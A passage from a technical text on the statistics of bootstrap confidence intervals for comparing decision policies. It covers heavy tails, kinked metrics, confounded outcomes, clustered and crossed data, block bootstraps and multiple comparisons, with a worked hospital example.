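Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, sets out the argument formally. Let Gₙ(τ, F) be the probability that the scaled error of a metric is at most τ when n items come from a population F. The true population is F₀, and the test set, treated as a population, is Fₙ. The analyst needs Gₙ(τ, F₀) and computes Gₙ(τ, Fₙ) instead. As n grows, Fₙ approaches F₀, so the substitution works if similar populations give the metric similar sampling distributions. The bootstrap is consistent if the largest gap between its distribution and the correct limiting distribution,

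sup over τ of |Gₙ(τ, Fₙ) − G∞(τ, F₀)|,

shrinks to zero in probability as n increases.

Enno Mammen published a theorem in 1992 showing that the bootstrap is consistent for an average if and only if the average, suitably centred and scaled, approaches a normal distribution. In an ordinary comparison of policies, the bootstrap is consistent if the items are independent draws from one population, their costs have finite variance, and the metric changes smoothly with the data.

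"Smoothly" means that a straight line approximates the metric well near its true value. The error in the metric is then roughly a weighted sum of errors in averages, which is approximately normal. Mean cost and accuracy are already averages. F1 is a function of three averages (the shares of correct detections, false alarms and misses), and a signed fairness gap is a function of each group's share of cases and errors. Both functions are smooth as long as their denominators stay well away from zero.

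### How fast the coverage error shrinks

Consistency describes a limit and leaves open how good the interval is at 1,000 items. With independent items and finite variance, the main source of error is usually skewness. Hesterberg gives approximations for a mean in terms of κ = γ/(6√n), where γ is the skewness of the items. The percentile interval ends at about

mean + SE × [κ(z² − 1) ± z],

while an interval that fully corrected for skewness would end at

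mean + SE × [κ(2z² + 1) ± z],

with z = 1.96. The percentile interval therefore makes about a third of the necessary shift.

The cost differences in the worked example have a skewness of −3.5, because of the 60 savings of 9, so κ is −0.019. The true difference should lie below the interval in 2.5% of test sets and above it in 2.5%, but these formulas give about 3.1% and 1.9%. The two errors nearly cancel, so total coverage stays close to 95%. The errors are also conservative for a claim that policy B saves money, because the true saving is smaller than the interval's smallest saving less often than the intended 2.5%.

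The error in the miss rate at each end of the interval shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Getting both miss rates within 0.25 percentage points of the intended 2.5% would take about 6,500 cases. The error in total coverage shrinks faster, roughly like 1/n, because the leading errors at the two ends have opposite signs and cancel.

The bootstrap t interval is more accurate in theory. The method divides each resample's θ* − θ̂ by that resample's own standard error, and uses the percentiles of these ratios in place of ±1.96 in the usual formula. The coverage error at each end shrinks like 1/n. Horowitz gives a coverage error that shrinks like 1/n² for a version that extends equally far on both sides of θ̂.

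Horowitz's derivation of these faster rates assumes continuous data, but many test sets violate this assumption because a count of errors can take only whole values. In the accuracy comparison, where the human corrected 60 cases, each possible count near the end of the interval has a probability of about 0.8%. Coverage therefore changes in steps of roughly that size, which no smooth correction removes. For accuracy and error rates, it is safer to expect the ordinary rate.

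### Errors that never occur in the test set

Suppose one type of catastrophic error carries a loss of 1,000, and policy B made no such error on the 1,000 test cases. The bootstrap interval for B's loss from such errors then has zero width, as it does for a perfect score on 20 test items, because no resample can contain an error that the test set lacks.

If the true rate of catastrophic errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent cases is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an exact 95% upper confidence bound of p = 0.0030. At a cost of 1,000 each, catastrophic errors could therefore cost up to 3.0 per case on average, nearly four times the mean cost of 0.80 observed for policy B.

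If the true rate were 1 per 1,000, about 37% of test sets would contain no catastrophic error. Each of those would produce a zero-width interval that missed the true cost of 1.0 per case, so coverage could not exceed 63%. With one observed error, the percentile interval runs from 0 to 3.0 per case, but the exact 95% interval extends to 5.6.

This doesn't contradict the consistency result, which holds the error rate fixed as n grows, so that the expected number of errors grows too. A test set of 1,000 cases is large for an error that occurs in 12% of them but tiny for one that occurs in 0.1%. An analyst can easily recognise a zero-width interval from 20 items as a small-sample problem, but can easily overlook the same problem when there are 1,000 cases and the interval for ordinary costs looks plausible.

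Pairing does not solve the problem either, because it cancels the catastrophic errors that both policies make but not those that only policy B makes. If the test set contains none of the latter, the bound on their rate is again 3 per 1,000, and a rate that high would more than offset the observed saving of 0.40 per case. Lowering the bound on their expected cost to 0.10 per case would take about 30,000 cases without a catastrophic error. With fewer cases, it is better to report the bootstrap interval for ordinary costs and the exact bound for catastrophic ones separately than to combine them in one interval that obscures the catastrophic risk.

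### Heavy-tailed costs

Costs taken from a cost table have finite variance because the table has a largest entry. Costs measured in money, such as losses from fraud or system failures, may have no obvious upper limit. A standard model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of items costing more than x is x^(−α) for x above 1. A smaller tail index α makes the largest costs more extreme. When α is 1.5, the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite.

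In a test set of 1,000 such items, the largest cost is typically around 100. But in about 3% of test sets, at least one item costs more than 1,000, and that item alone adds more than 1 to the average. The other 97% of test sets contain no such item for the bootstrap to resample.

A very large item in the test set also distorts the bootstrap. It is missing from about 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37% and twice in 18%, so each replicate depends heavily on how many times the item was drawn. The influence of any single item fades as n grows if the variance is finite, but if the variance is infinite, the few largest items continue to dominate, and their sizes differ from one test set to the next.

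Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that when the variance is infinite, the bootstrap distribution converges to a random distribution that depends on the sample, instead of the correct fixed one. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) showed that the bootstrap of a mean works with probability one only if the variance is finite. Under a weaker definition of "works", the mean must still have a normal limit.

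One remedy is to draw resamples of m items instead of n, where m grows with n but m/n shrinks to zero. Most resamples then omit the largest item, so the extremes vary between resamples more like they would between real test sets. The analyst has to rescale the results from size m to size n, which requires knowing α. With finite variance, the error of a mean shrinks like 1/√n. When α is 1.5, it shrinks like 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as many items.

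Romano and Wolf (1999), in *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*, avoid estimating α, which is difficult even with more than a thousand observations. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw many subsets of b items without replacement, with b much smaller than n.
2. For each subset, compute √b × (subset mean − full mean) / (subset standard deviation), and find the value c that 95% of these ratios do not exceed in absolute size.
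3. Report the full mean plus or minus c × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of all n items.

Dividing by the subset's own standard deviation cancels the unknown scale. To choose the subset size b, Romano and Wolf compute the interval for a range of sizes and pick one near which the endpoints barely change.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated samples of 100 Pareto costs. With α at 1.5, the standard normal interval contained the true mean in 68% of samples and their interval did so in 88%. With α at 1.1, the figures were 24% and 61%. Their interval improved coverage, but at this sample size coverage was still low for the heaviest tails. The normal interval had at least 92% coverage when the heavy tails were symmetric, so much of its low coverage on Pareto costs came from the combination of heavy tails and skewness. They did not include the ordinary bootstrap in the comparison.

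Subsampling is a poor default for well-behaved data. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013) report in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* that subsampling methods give much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap. According to Horowitz, the ordinary bootstrap is usually more accurate than subsampling when it is consistent, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, compared with n^(−1/3) for subsampling.

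Most real losses have a ceiling, such as the size of a loan, so their variance is finite and the bootstrap is consistent. But the interval can still be unreliable if the ceiling is far above every loss in the test set. A quick check is to recompute the comparison without the item with the largest loss. If the conclusion changes, the interval depends too much on that item to be trusted.

### Metrics with a kink

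Some metrics have a corner, where no straight line approximates them. Suppose an analyst reports a policy's mean saving, or zero if the mean is negative, so the metric is max(0, mean saving). If the true saving is exactly zero, the metric is 0 on half of all test sets and positive on the other half. The bootstrap does not reproduce this split, because the share of replicates equal to 0 depends on the observed saving. That share is 16% when the observed saving is one standard error above zero and 84% when it is one standard error below.

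A larger test set does not help, because the observed saving and its standard error shrink together, so their ratio stays just as variable. Fang and Santos (2014) proved more generally, in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, that if the underlying estimates have a normal limit, the standard bootstrap is consistent for a function of them if and only if the function is fully differentiable at the true value. A kink anywhere else does not affect consistency. In practice, however, the true value has to be several standard errors from the kink, so that nearly all resamples fall on the same side of it.

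A bootstrap interval can still be good when the bootstrap distribution is inconsistent. The percentile interval for max(0, mean saving) is the ordinary interval with negative values replaced by zero. If the true mean saving is zero, this interval contains zero in about 97.5% of test sets. The percentile interval does much worse for the absolute value of a mean, which has a kink at zero. If the true mean is zero and the costs are continuous, every replicate is positive, so the interval never contains the true value. Absolute fairness gaps have the same kink.

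When an analyst reports the result of the better of two policies, the reported value is the maximum of two means, which is not differentiable where the means are equal. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) note in *Valuing Winners* that standard inference fails at such ties.

Fang and Santos repair the bootstrap by applying it to the underlying mean, which has no kink, and separately estimating how the metric responds to small changes near the true value. For max(0, mean saving), this involves deciding whether the true saving is clearly positive, clearly negative or too close to zero to tell. It is often simpler to report the signed saving with its ordinary interval, which also shows how large a loss is plausible.

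The ordinary bootstrap fails for worst-case metrics, such as the highest single cost, for a related reason. About 63% of resamples contain the item with the highest cost and therefore reproduce the observed maximum exactly. A new test set would almost never do so if costs are continuous. The ordinary bootstrap is therefore inconsistent for a sample maximum, although Horowitz cites conditions under which resamples smaller than the test set work.

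### Wrong labels and changed populations

So far, the difficulty has been estimating sampling error. Other errors are present in every resample, so they do not affect the spread of the replicates.

Suppose that each decision has two options and that 5% of the recorded "correct" answers are wrong at random. When the recorded answer is wrong, a policy's correct decision counts as an error and its incorrect decision counts as correct. If the true error rates are 12% for policy A and 6% for policy B, the expected measured rates are 15.8% and 10.4%, and the difference falls from 6.0 to 5.4 points. A million cases would produce a very narrow interval around 5.4.

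Random mistakes in the labels reduce the measured difference between the policies but do not reverse it. Mistakes that favour one policy can be worse. If the same person reviews cases for policy B and supplies the labels, that person's mistakes count as correct decisions for B and as errors for policy A wherever A was right.

Resampling also cannot detect a change in the population. Kojevnikov (2026), in *On the Conditional Consistency of the Bootstrap*, studies data in which every observation shares a common shock. The data contain only one instance of the shock, so resampling can recover only the distribution of results given that instance. For example, if all 1,000 cases come from one year, every resample reflects the same economic conditions and staff.

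If the true difference in mean cost varied between years with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error for predicting a new year would be √(0.070² + 0.10²), or 0.12. The bootstrap standard error would still be 0.070, and it would fall to zero with unlimited cases from the same year. Estimating the variation between years requires data from several years.

### Outcomes seen only for the action taken

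The 1,000-case example assumes that the analyst knows the correct decision for every case, but historical records often lack this information. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital may learn whether patients have a disease only if it tests them. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) work out what an analyst can still conclude from such records about the difference in performance between an existing policy and a proposed one.

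Consider a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients. A decision is correct if it tests an ill patient or leaves a healthy one untested.

| | New policy would test | New policy would not test |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy tested | 300 patients, outcomes known | 100 patients, 20 of them ill |
| Old policy did not test | 100 patients, outcomes unknown | 500 patients, outcomes unknown |

The two policies make the same decision on 800 of the patients, including the 500 whom neither would test. Both policies are right or wrong together about each of those 500, so these patients cancel out of the difference in accuracy. Finding the lowest and highest possible accuracy of each policy separately and then subtracting ignores this. With 600 unknown outcomes, that method gives a range from −54 to +66 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

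Only the 200 patients on whom the policies disagree matter. Among the 100 whom only the old policy tested, the new policy would be right about the 80 healthy patients and the old policy was right about the 20 ill ones. If s of the 100 patients whom only the new policy would test are ill, the difference in accuracy, new minus old, is

(s + 80 − 20 − (100 − s)) / 1,000 = (2s − 40) / 1,000.

Since s can be anything from 0 to 100, the difference lies between −4 and +16 points. The cancellation has reduced the width of this range from 120 points to 20. But Guerdan and colleagues find no improvement for the share of tested patients who are ill, because the hospital already knows the outcomes of the cases that cancel.

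To narrow the range further, the analyst has to assume something about the untested patients. Guerdan and colleagues, for example, assume that the risk of untested patients differs from that of tested patients with the same recorded characteristics by at most a factor Λ in either direction. Suppose that 30% of comparable tested patients were ill. If Λ is 1.2, between 25 and 36 of the 100 untested patients are ill, and the new policy is more accurate by 1.0 to 3.2 points. If Λ is 1.5, the range extends down to zero. The analyst can therefore be sure that the new policy is better only by assuming that doctors' unrecorded reasons for testing changed the risk by a factor of less than 1.5. With a larger factor, the new policy could be better or worse, and the analyst cannot determine the size of the factor from the records.

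Another option is to use differences in how often doctors test. If the hospital assigns patients to doctors at random, the outcomes of patients who saw frequent testers provide some information about patients whom other doctors would not have tested.

The endpoints −4 and +16 are also subject to sampling error, so each needs its own confidence interval, which an analyst can compute with the bootstrap. Ten times as many patients would narrow those intervals but would not change the 20-point gap between the endpoints. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, a subgroup with 8% of the population had tighter bounds than the whole population because the existing policy had selected 65% of the subgroup, compared with 50% overall.

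They also applied the method to a synthetic version of the records of about 48,000 patients whom doctors had considered for a care programme. The existing policy combined doctors' judgement with an algorithm's risk score, and the proposed one used an algorithm alone. With Λ at 1.2, the share of unenrolled patients who were wrongly left out would have been larger under the proposed policy in every group except White patients under 65. When wrongly leaving out a patient was weighted ten times as heavily as an unnecessary enrolment, the proposed policy also had a higher expected loss.

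The real programme had enrolled only about 1% of patients, which made the bounds too wide to be informative without strong assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and sampled 2,000 of the others, which raised the enrolment rate to 18%. They do not present this as a conclusion about the real programme.

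## Mathematical theory when test items are not independent

The standard error of 0.070 for the difference in mean cost assumes that the 1,000 cases are independent. When the cases come in clusters, the observed difference is still a fair estimate of the true difference, but it varies more between test sets than an ordinary bootstrap interval implies.

### How test items come to be related

Questions about a single document, such as an invoice, form a cluster. Miller gives the reading tests DROP and SQuAD as examples, along with MGSM, which has 2,500 items because it presents each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Items also form a cluster when a designer fills one template with different names and numbers, or when an analyst collects five answers to each question and counts every answer as an item.

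Test items from the same person or institution also form groups. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of sentences spoken by therapists. Each therapist has a style of speech, and a classifier may perform better on some styles than on others. Repeated hospital visits by one patient are related in a similar way, as are different patients who share a hospital's staff and record-keeping.

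Cases in time order, such as days on a river, have no such clear boundaries, because the resemblance between them fades gradually.

### The design effect

Let dᵢ be the difference in cost between the two policies on item i, and d̄ the average of these differences. The variance of an average of n quantities is the sum of all their covariances, divided by n². If items in different clusters are independent, only two kinds of term remain:

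Var(d̄) = (1/n²) [Σᵢ Var(dᵢ) + Σ_c Σ_{i≠j in c} Cov(dᵢ, dⱼ)].

The second sum runs over all pairs of different items within the same cluster c. The ordinary bootstrap omits this sum because it draws each row separately, which makes the rows of a resample independent of one another even if the original items were not. The variance of the replicates is (1/n²) Σᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)², which estimates only the first sum. Drawing more replicates or applying the BCa correction does not fix this omission.

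Now suppose that every cluster has m items, every item has variance σ², and any two items in one cluster have correlation ρ. Each item then has m − 1 partners, and each pair contributes a covariance of ρσ². The formula becomes

Var(d̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so clustering makes no difference, and rises to m when ρ is 1, so each cluster provides only as much information as a single item.

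Suppose the 1,000 cases come from 20 hospitals, with 50 cases each, and the cost differences have an intraclass correlation of 0.15. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.15 = 8.35, so the data give about as much precision as 1,000/8.35, or 120, independent cases. The standard error grows by a factor of √8.35, from 0.070 to 0.201, and the 95% interval widens from (−0.54, −0.26) to (−0.79, −0.01).

Even this interval is slightly too narrow. The multiplier 1.96 is right when the analyst knows the standard error almost exactly, but here the analyst has to estimate it from differences among only 20 hospitals. The usual correction is to take the multiplier from a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. With 19 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.09, and the interval becomes −0.82 to +0.02. This interval includes zero, so the saving, which had looked almost six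 standard errors from zero, is no longer statistically significant.

Even unlimited cases from each of the 20 hospitals would reduce the standard error only from 0.201 to 0.191, because the differences between hospitals would remain. If the same 1,000 cases came from 200 hospitals with five cases each, the design effect would be 1.6 and the standard error 0.088. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore spread it over many clusters, unless adding a cluster is very expensive.

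Even a small correlation can matter in large clusters. With 50 cases per hospital, an intraclass correlation of 0.02 roughly doubles the variance.

### Correlated scores and correlated differences

The relevant correlation is between the paired differences. Each policy's costs can be strongly correlated within hospitals without affecting the comparison. If one hospital keeps poor records, for example, both policies may make more errors there, but the shared increase in cost cancels out of the difference.

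For two different cases i and j in one hospital, the covariance of the differences is

Cov(dᵢ, dⱼ) = Cov(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) + Cov(Bᵢ, Bⱼ) − 2 Cov(Aᵢ, Bⱼ),

where A and B are the policies' costs, and the last term assumes that it makes no difference which case is i and which is j. In the example, the variance is 10.56 for policy A's costs and 5.56 for policy B's. Suppose that each policy's costs have an intraclass correlation of 0.15. The first two covariances are then 1.58 and 0.83. If the hospitals that are expensive under A are equally unusual under B, the last term removes nearly all of this, and the differences have an intraclass correlation of only 0.02. The design effect is about 2. If a hospital's effect on A's costs is unrelated to its effect on B's, nothing cancels. The intraclass correlation of the differences is then 0.50, and the design effect is about 25.

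An analyst cannot take the intraclass correlation from a study of one policy's accuracy and use it to compare two policies. Comparisons need particular care when only policy B sends cases to human reviewers, because reviewers' skill may differ between hospitals and this would not affect policy A.

### The clustered standard error

An analyst who has the item-level results does not need to estimate ρ. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

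SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄))²].

Squaring a cluster's total includes the products of different items, which the ordinary formula leaves out. Miller gives the clustered formula for paired comparisons and describes the clustered standard error as a "sliding scale" between items that are perfectly correlated within clusters and items that are uncorrelated. The formula allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, as long as the clusters are independent of each other.

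Here is one way the 60 cases that the human corrected could be distributed over the 20 hospitals. Each hospital also has seven needless reviews. The mean total cost difference per hospital is −400/20 = −20.

| Number of hospitals | Corrected cases in each | Total cost difference in each | Deviation from −20 | Squared deviations, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | −128 | −108 | 23,328 |
| 1 | 14 | −119 | −99 | 9,801 |
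| 16 | 1 | −2 | +18 | 5,184 |
| 1 | 0 | +7 | +27 | 729 |

The squared deviations add up to 39,042, so the clustered standard error is √39,042/1,000, or 0.198. Many programs multiply this by √(20/19) to allow for the small number of clusters, which gives 0.203. The intraclass correlation in these data is about 0.15, and the design effect gave almost the same standard error, 0.201.

The table also shows why the interval is so wide. Three hospitals account for 44 of the 60 corrected cases. At the other 17, policy B saved only 25 over 850 cases, or 0.03 per case. Another sample of 20 hospitals might easily include one such hospital, or six. The evidence for a gain in accuracy is stronger. The gain's clustered standard error is 2.2 percentage points, three times the earlier figure, but its t-based interval of 1.4 to 10.6 points still excludes zero.

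### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap obtains the same kind of interval by resampling. With G clusters, the steps are:

1. Draw G cluster numbers at random from 1 to G, with replacement.
2. Copy every item from each drawn cluster into the resample. If a cluster comes up twice, copy all its items twice.
3. Compute every metric for every policy on this resample, including all denominators, and store the differences between policies.
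4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 and take percentiles as before.

The method assumes that there are many clusters, drawn independently from a large population. It needs no assumption about how items within a cluster are related, because resampling always keeps them together. For a mean over clusters of equal size, infinitely many resamples would give exactly the clustered standard error above.

After drawing a cluster of m items, the hierarchical bootstrap also draws m items with replacement from within it. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) recommends deciding whether to include this step based on how the data were sampled. Researchers who picked schools at random and tested every pupil should resample only schools, while those who also sampled pupils within each school should resample both schools and pupils.

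For an average, this advice leads to intervals that are too wide when there are many clusters. A hospital's average over 50 sampled cases already reflects the luck of which 50 cases it supplied. Drawing whole hospitals reproduces that luck together with the real differences between hospitals, and redrawing the cases adds it a second time. With many clusters of equal size, the hierarchical bootstrap multiplies the correct variance by

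1 + (m − 1)(1 − ρ) / (m[1 + (m − 1)ρ]).

In the hospital example this factor is 1.10, so the standard error is only 5% too large. With three items per cluster and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 22% too large. If the items are independent, the factor is close to 2 for large clusters, so the standard error is about 40% too large.

The extra width can help when there are few clusters, because cluster bootstrap intervals are then too narrow. Saravanan et al. (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, and Anglin use simulations to study this trade-off. But the two errors cancel only by accident, and how much they cancel depends on m, ρ and G.

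### Few clusters and unequal clusters

When G is small, a percentile interval from the cluster bootstrap is too narrow for two reasons. The standard deviation of the replicates is too small by a factor of √((G − 1)/G), and the percentiles don't account for uncertainty in the estimated spread, as a t distribution would. If the cluster averages are normally distributed and the clusters are the same size, the combined effect is roughly as follows.

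| Clusters | Multiplier in the percentile interval | Correct t multiplier | Coverage of the percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 20 | 1.91 | 2.09 | 93% |
| 50 | 1.94 | 2.01 | 94% |

The number of items does not appear in the table. Ten hospitals with a million cases each are still ten clusters.

In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) warn that standard tests with clustered errors reject too often with five to thirty clusters. They study versions of the bootstrap t interval that resample clusters and use each resample's clustered standard error.

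*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) notes that even the t correction can be unreliable when clusters are few or differ greatly from one another. In the hospital data, for example, a cluster bootstrap of the 20 hospitals gives a percentile interval of about −0.79 to −0.03, which excludes zero, whereas the t interval includes it. The upper end of the bootstrap interval depends on the 3.9% of resamples that contain none of the three hospitals with large savings. Each of these resamples has an average saving close to 0.03. No resample can contain a kind of hospital that is absent from the test set, such as one in which reviewers waste a great deal of effort.

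Cameron and colleagues proposed one remedy, the wild cluster bootstrap. To test whether the true difference is zero, each replicate randomly selects hospitals, each with probability 1/2, and reverses the sign of all their cost differences. The new average is then divided by its clustered standard error. The p-value is the share of replicates in which this ratio is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five hospitals there are only 32 patterns of signs, so a two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/32, or about 0.06.

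On the hospital data, this test gives a p-value of 0.001, compared with about 0.06 from the t distribution. The smaller value is misleading because the test compares the observed saving with outcomes that could not happen. Reversing the signs creates hospitals in which policy B costs 128 more than policy A, but B can lose at most 1 per case, or 50 per hospital. A method that assumes savings and losses are symmetric is unreliable when large savings are possible but equally large losses are not.

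Another remedy is the cluster jackknife, which leaves out each cluster in turn, recomputes the difference, and estimates the standard error from how much the results vary. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* reports that it tends to be more reliable than the usual clustered standard error, especially when clusters differ greatly. For a simple mean over clusters of equal size, it gives the same 0.203 as the standard formula with its correction. The jackknife also shows how much the result depends on any one cluster. Without one of the two hospitals that had 15 corrected cases, the saving falls from 0.40 to 0.29 per case.

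Unequal cluster sizes make the problem worse. The m in the design effect should then be Σm_c²/n, which is the average, over items, of the size of the cluster each item belongs to. Anglin suggests the ordinary average cluster size as a reasonable approximation, which it is when sizes are similar. But suppose one hospital supplies 525 of the 1,000 cases and the other 19 supply 25 each. The average hospital still supplies 50 cases, which would give a design effect of 8.35. Averaged over cases, however, the hospital size is 287.5, so the true design effect is 44 and the 1,000 cases are equivalent to only 23 independent ones.

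The cluster bootstrap is also unstable on such data. The large hospital is missing from about 36% of resamples, which contain 500 cases instead of 1,000. When it is drawn twice, it makes up most of the resample. If a single cluster dominates, reporting its result separately is better than relying on a general formula.

### Items that belong to two kinds of cluster

Clusters can be crossed rather than nested. If 50 reviewers each judge the same 100 documents, two of the 5,000 decisions may share a document or a reviewer. Whether decisions are grouped by document or by reviewer, the clusters are not independent of one another, because every reviewer judges every document. Resampling whole documents does not account for the dependence between decisions by the same reviewer.

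Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a method for this case. Arrange the data in a table with one row per document and one column per reviewer. Then:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement.
2. Independently draw as many columns as the table has, with replacement.
3. Keep the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet, and compute every metric for every policy on them.
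4. Repeat and take percentiles.

In a resample, each cell appears as many times as its row's count multiplied by its column's count. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example with people responding to words. If a resample contains one person twice and one word three times, each of that person's responses to that word appears six times. If the person originally gave five responses to the word, the resample contains 30. Combinations missing from the original data stay missing, so the table need not be complete.

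Owen's analysis assumes that each result is the sum of an overall mean, a row effect, a column effect and a remainder, all uncorrelated, with variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E². Let ν_A be the average number of items in an item's row, counting itself, and ν_B the same for columns. For N items, the variances are approximately:

| | N × variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| True value | ν_A σ_A² + ν_B σ_B² + σ_E² |
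| Drawing single items | σ_A² + σ_B² + σ_E² |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | (ν_A + 2)σ_A² + (ν_B + 2)σ_B² + 3σ_E² |

Suppose that documents account for 10% of the variance, reviewers for 5% and the remainder for 85%. With 50 decisions per document and 100 per reviewer, the first row of the table is 10.85 times the total variance of an item. Drawing single items gives 1, so the standard error is less than a third of the correct one. Drawing only documents gives 5.85, which makes the standard error 27% too small. The pigeonhole bootstrap gives about 12.85, which makes the standard error 9% too large.

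Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can give exactly the right variance for crossed data, even for the mean of a complete table. A slightly wide interval is therefore a reasonable compromise, but less so when neither rows nor columns matter, because the pigeonhole bootstrap then gives three times the correct variance. Owen points out that subtracting twice the single-item variance would remove the excess, though the resulting estimate can be negative.

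Owen applied the method to about 100 million film ratings from Netflix, in which ν was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. Ratings given on Sundays were 0.02 points higher on average than those given on Tuesdays. Even after allowing for both customers and films, this small difference was about eight standard deviations from zero, so the ten resamples Owen used were enough to detect it.

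*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) later proved that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid in large samples, meaning many clusters of every kind, for means and for smooth functions of the data such as F1. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the idea to three or more crossed factors, such as document, reviewer and language, by resampling each factor separately.

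### Cases in time order

For ordered cases, let ρ_k be the correlation between cost differences k steps apart. If these correlations stay the same over time, the variance of the average is

Var(d̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/n)ρ_k],

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. Suppose that neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.8, days two apart 0.64, and so on. The factor in square brackets is then close to 9, and the 1,208 test days on the Columbia River would be worth about 134 independent days.

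The block bootstrap preserves most of this dependence by drawing runs of consecutive items:

1. Choose a block length L.
2. Draw starting points at random, with replacement, from the n − L + 1 possible ones, and take L consecutive items from each until the resample has n items.
3. Compute every metric for every policy on the joined blocks.
4. Repeat and take percentiles.

The method assumes that the process behind the data does not change over time and that cases far apart are nearly independent. Items on either side of a join between blocks are unrelated, so every block length loses some of the correlation. In the example, blocks of 10 days reproduce a factor of 5.4 instead of 9, which makes the standard error 22% too small. Blocks of 30 days reproduce 7.7, which makes it 8% too small, but 1,208 days contain only about 40 separate blocks of that length, so the estimate becomes noisier. In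 theory, the best block length for estimating a variance grows like the cube root of n. It also depends on how quickly the correlation fades, so it is sensible to try several lengths and see whether the interval changes.

The river data cover only August to November, so a block should not run from the end of one November into the following August. Conditions may also differ between years, and blocks shorter than a season cannot capture that variation. Resampling whole seasons would capture it, but the 1,208 days may amount to only ten seasons, too few for a reliable percentile interval.

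### Choosing the resampling unit

A resample should imitate the collection of a new test set, so the resampling unit should be whatever the analyst would draw afresh. If new cases would come from new hospitals, the unit is the hospital. When clusters are nested, resampling only the highest level is usually enough, because drawing whole hospitals also keeps together all visits by one patient and all questions about one visit.

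*The wild bootstrap for multilevel models* (2015) applies the same reasoning to two common designs. When the data are repeated measurements of individuals, the researcher should draw individuals and keep all their measurements. When the clusters are countries, it is more appropriate to keep the countries fixed and draw people within each one, because a study of EU members, for example, is not meant to describe a random new set of countries.

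Economists have often favoured a simpler rule. In a 2015 survey, Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller described a consensus for using larger clusters as long as there are enough of them. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that this rule can make standard errors much too large. In a sample of 2.6 million Americans from all 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, they estimated how earnings differ between people with and without some college education. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. Their own method, which takes into account that the sample included every state, gave 0.0035.

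The amount by which clustering changes the standard error does not show which figure is right. An earlier version of the paper (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with an artificial population of 10 million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. In a random sample of 1% of the people, clustering raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100. The smaller figure was correct, because every sample contained the same 100 clusters in nearly the same proportions. If the 100 clusters had been a small sample from thousands, the larger figure would have been correct for the same data.

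An analyst therefore needs to know how the test set was assembled. If q is the share of all clusters that the test set includes, Abadie and colleagues show that the correct variance is q times the variance that would apply if every cluster were present, plus (1 − q) times the clustered variance. The following comparison for the 20 hospitals assumes that they contribute equally to the population and uses a multiplier of 1.96 throughout.

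| Hospitals in the population | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference in mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | 0.201 | −0.79 to −0.01 |
| 40 | 0.149 | −0.69 to −0.11 |
| Only the 20 in the test set | 0.064 | −0.53 to −0.27 |

In the last row, the bootstrap should keep all 20 hospitals and draw 50 cases with replacement within each. The standard error is slightly below the original 0.070 because the number of cases from each hospital no longer varies. For the middle row, Abadie and colleagues describe a bootstrap that duplicates each hospital to make an artificial population of 40, then draws 20 without replacement.

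Clustering is also unnecessary if the analyst drew the 1,000 cases individually at random from the whole population, even if some of them share a hospital. Abadie and colleagues give a second reason to cluster, which is that whole groups receive the same treatment. That reason would apply to a live trial in which some hospitals used policy A and others policy B, but not to a test in which every policy decides every item.

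This argument assumes a fixed population, but many evaluations are meant to apply to a larger one. A hospital chain that owns exactly these 20 hospitals can use the narrow interval to decide whether policy B would save money across the chain. A company that wants to sell policy B to hospitals outside the test set needs the wide interval.

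## Comparing many policies or tuning them on the same test set

The comparison of policies A and B involved one difference in cost, chosen in advance. Evaluators often test ten or more policies on the same items, or try many settings of one policy and keep the best. Separate 95% intervals are then misleading when read together.

### False findings and lucky winners

Suppose ten policies all have the same true cost as a benchmark, and the ten comparisons are independent. Each 95% interval wrongly excludes zero 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

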